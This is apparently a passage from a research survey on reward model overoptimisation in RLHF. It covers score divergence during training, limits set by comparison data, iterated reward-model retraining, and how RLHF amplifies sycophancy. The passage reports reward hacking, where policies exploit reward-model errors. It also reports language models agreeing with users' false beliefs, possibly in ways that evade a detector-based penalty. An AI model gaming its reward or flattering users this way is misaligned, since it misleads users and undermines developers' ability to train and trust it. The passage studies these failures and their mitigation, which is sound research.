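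Recent models can still get worse on the true score while improving on the score used for training. In a medical test described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The training scores came from written marking criteria, so the problem isn't limited to feedback from comparisons.

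It is unclear whether a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts how well it resists overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments suggest otherwise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models. Reward models that reason before judging do better on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers train a policy against them. Gao and colleagues' reward models all had the same design and differed mainly in size and data, which may explain why their test results better predicted how they held up under optimisation.

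#### How much data supports how much optimisation?

Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory treats each response's utility as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It proves that the average gain in true utility can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the allowed divergence and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. With p at 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit from the data is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.5. In the first case, the data become the limiting factor at 7.6 nats, or the best of about 5,400 responses. Moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the estimate, so Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in proportion to the logarithm of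 pM.

They tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true utility. Smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each one, the researchers found the highest true utility it could achieve by picking the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, growth in proportion to the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger models, the square root fitted significantly better than all the alternatives.

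The results support the general conclusion that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, but all the test prompts were new, so the reward models must have generalised from one prompt to another. The comparisons also came from a model rather than people.

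#### Repeating the comparisons

Fresh comparisons let developers retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds

$$b\,d\ln k$$

to the final true utility. Going from one round to three adds as much as going from three to nine. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

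*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but it levelled off after about three and never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. This discards any flaws the policy picked up from earlier reward models, but it also limits how far the policy can move.

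### Sycophancy

Optimisation can cause harm even when the estimate matches people's answers perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models that agree with a user's false belief. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, an accurate reward model will learn this preference, and training will make the language model more likely to agree.

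Under the formula for the best policy in the previous section, training multiplies the probability of each response by

$$e^{r/\kappa}$$

where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. A smaller κ means stronger optimisation. Let p be the original probability that the model agrees with the false belief, m₁ the average of this multiplier over agreeing responses, and m₀ its average over correcting ones. The probability of agreement then changes by

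$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model originally agrees 20% of the time. Agreeing has a reward of 1 and correcting the user has a reward of 0. With κ at 1, the probability of agreement rises to 40%, and with κ at one third it rises to 83%. If the model originally agreed only 0.1% of the time, setting κ to 1 would raise the probability to just 0.3%. A model that is already confident of the right answer is much less vulnerable to weak optimisation.

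The average reward for a type of response doesn't always show whether optimisation will make it more common. Suppose instead that 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.5, but the remaining 1% are charming enough to get 8. Corrections still get 0. Agreeing responses now have the lower average reward, and weak optimisation, with κ at 10, reduces agreement from 20% to 19%. Stronger optimisation, with κ at 1, raises it to 88%, because the few charming responses become much more common. Someone who ran only a short trial with weak optimisation might have concluded that training makes the model more honest.

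Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. When the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement gets the higher average reward if its average log-odds of winning these comparisons are positive. Agreement can win most of the comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if it wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, its average log-odds are slightly negative.

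To measure how common the problem is, the researchers wrote false beliefs into factual questions and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling then made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

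More comparisons from the same people would only measure their preference for agreement more precisely. Staying close to the original policy would limit the increase in agreement, but it would also limit improvement in other respects. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the preference may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the false belief.

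They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \kappa\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first Sydney example this is exactly one point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. In the example with the charming responses and κ at 1, it is 3.4 points. That brings agreement back to 20%, but 98% of the agreeing responses would then be charming, and charming agreement may be more persuasive than the agreement it replaces.

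Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this correction gives the one closest to the policy ordinary training would produce. They didn't train a model with it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, including implied agreement. This detector is also an estimate, so training would favour responses that support the user's mistake in ways the detector misses.
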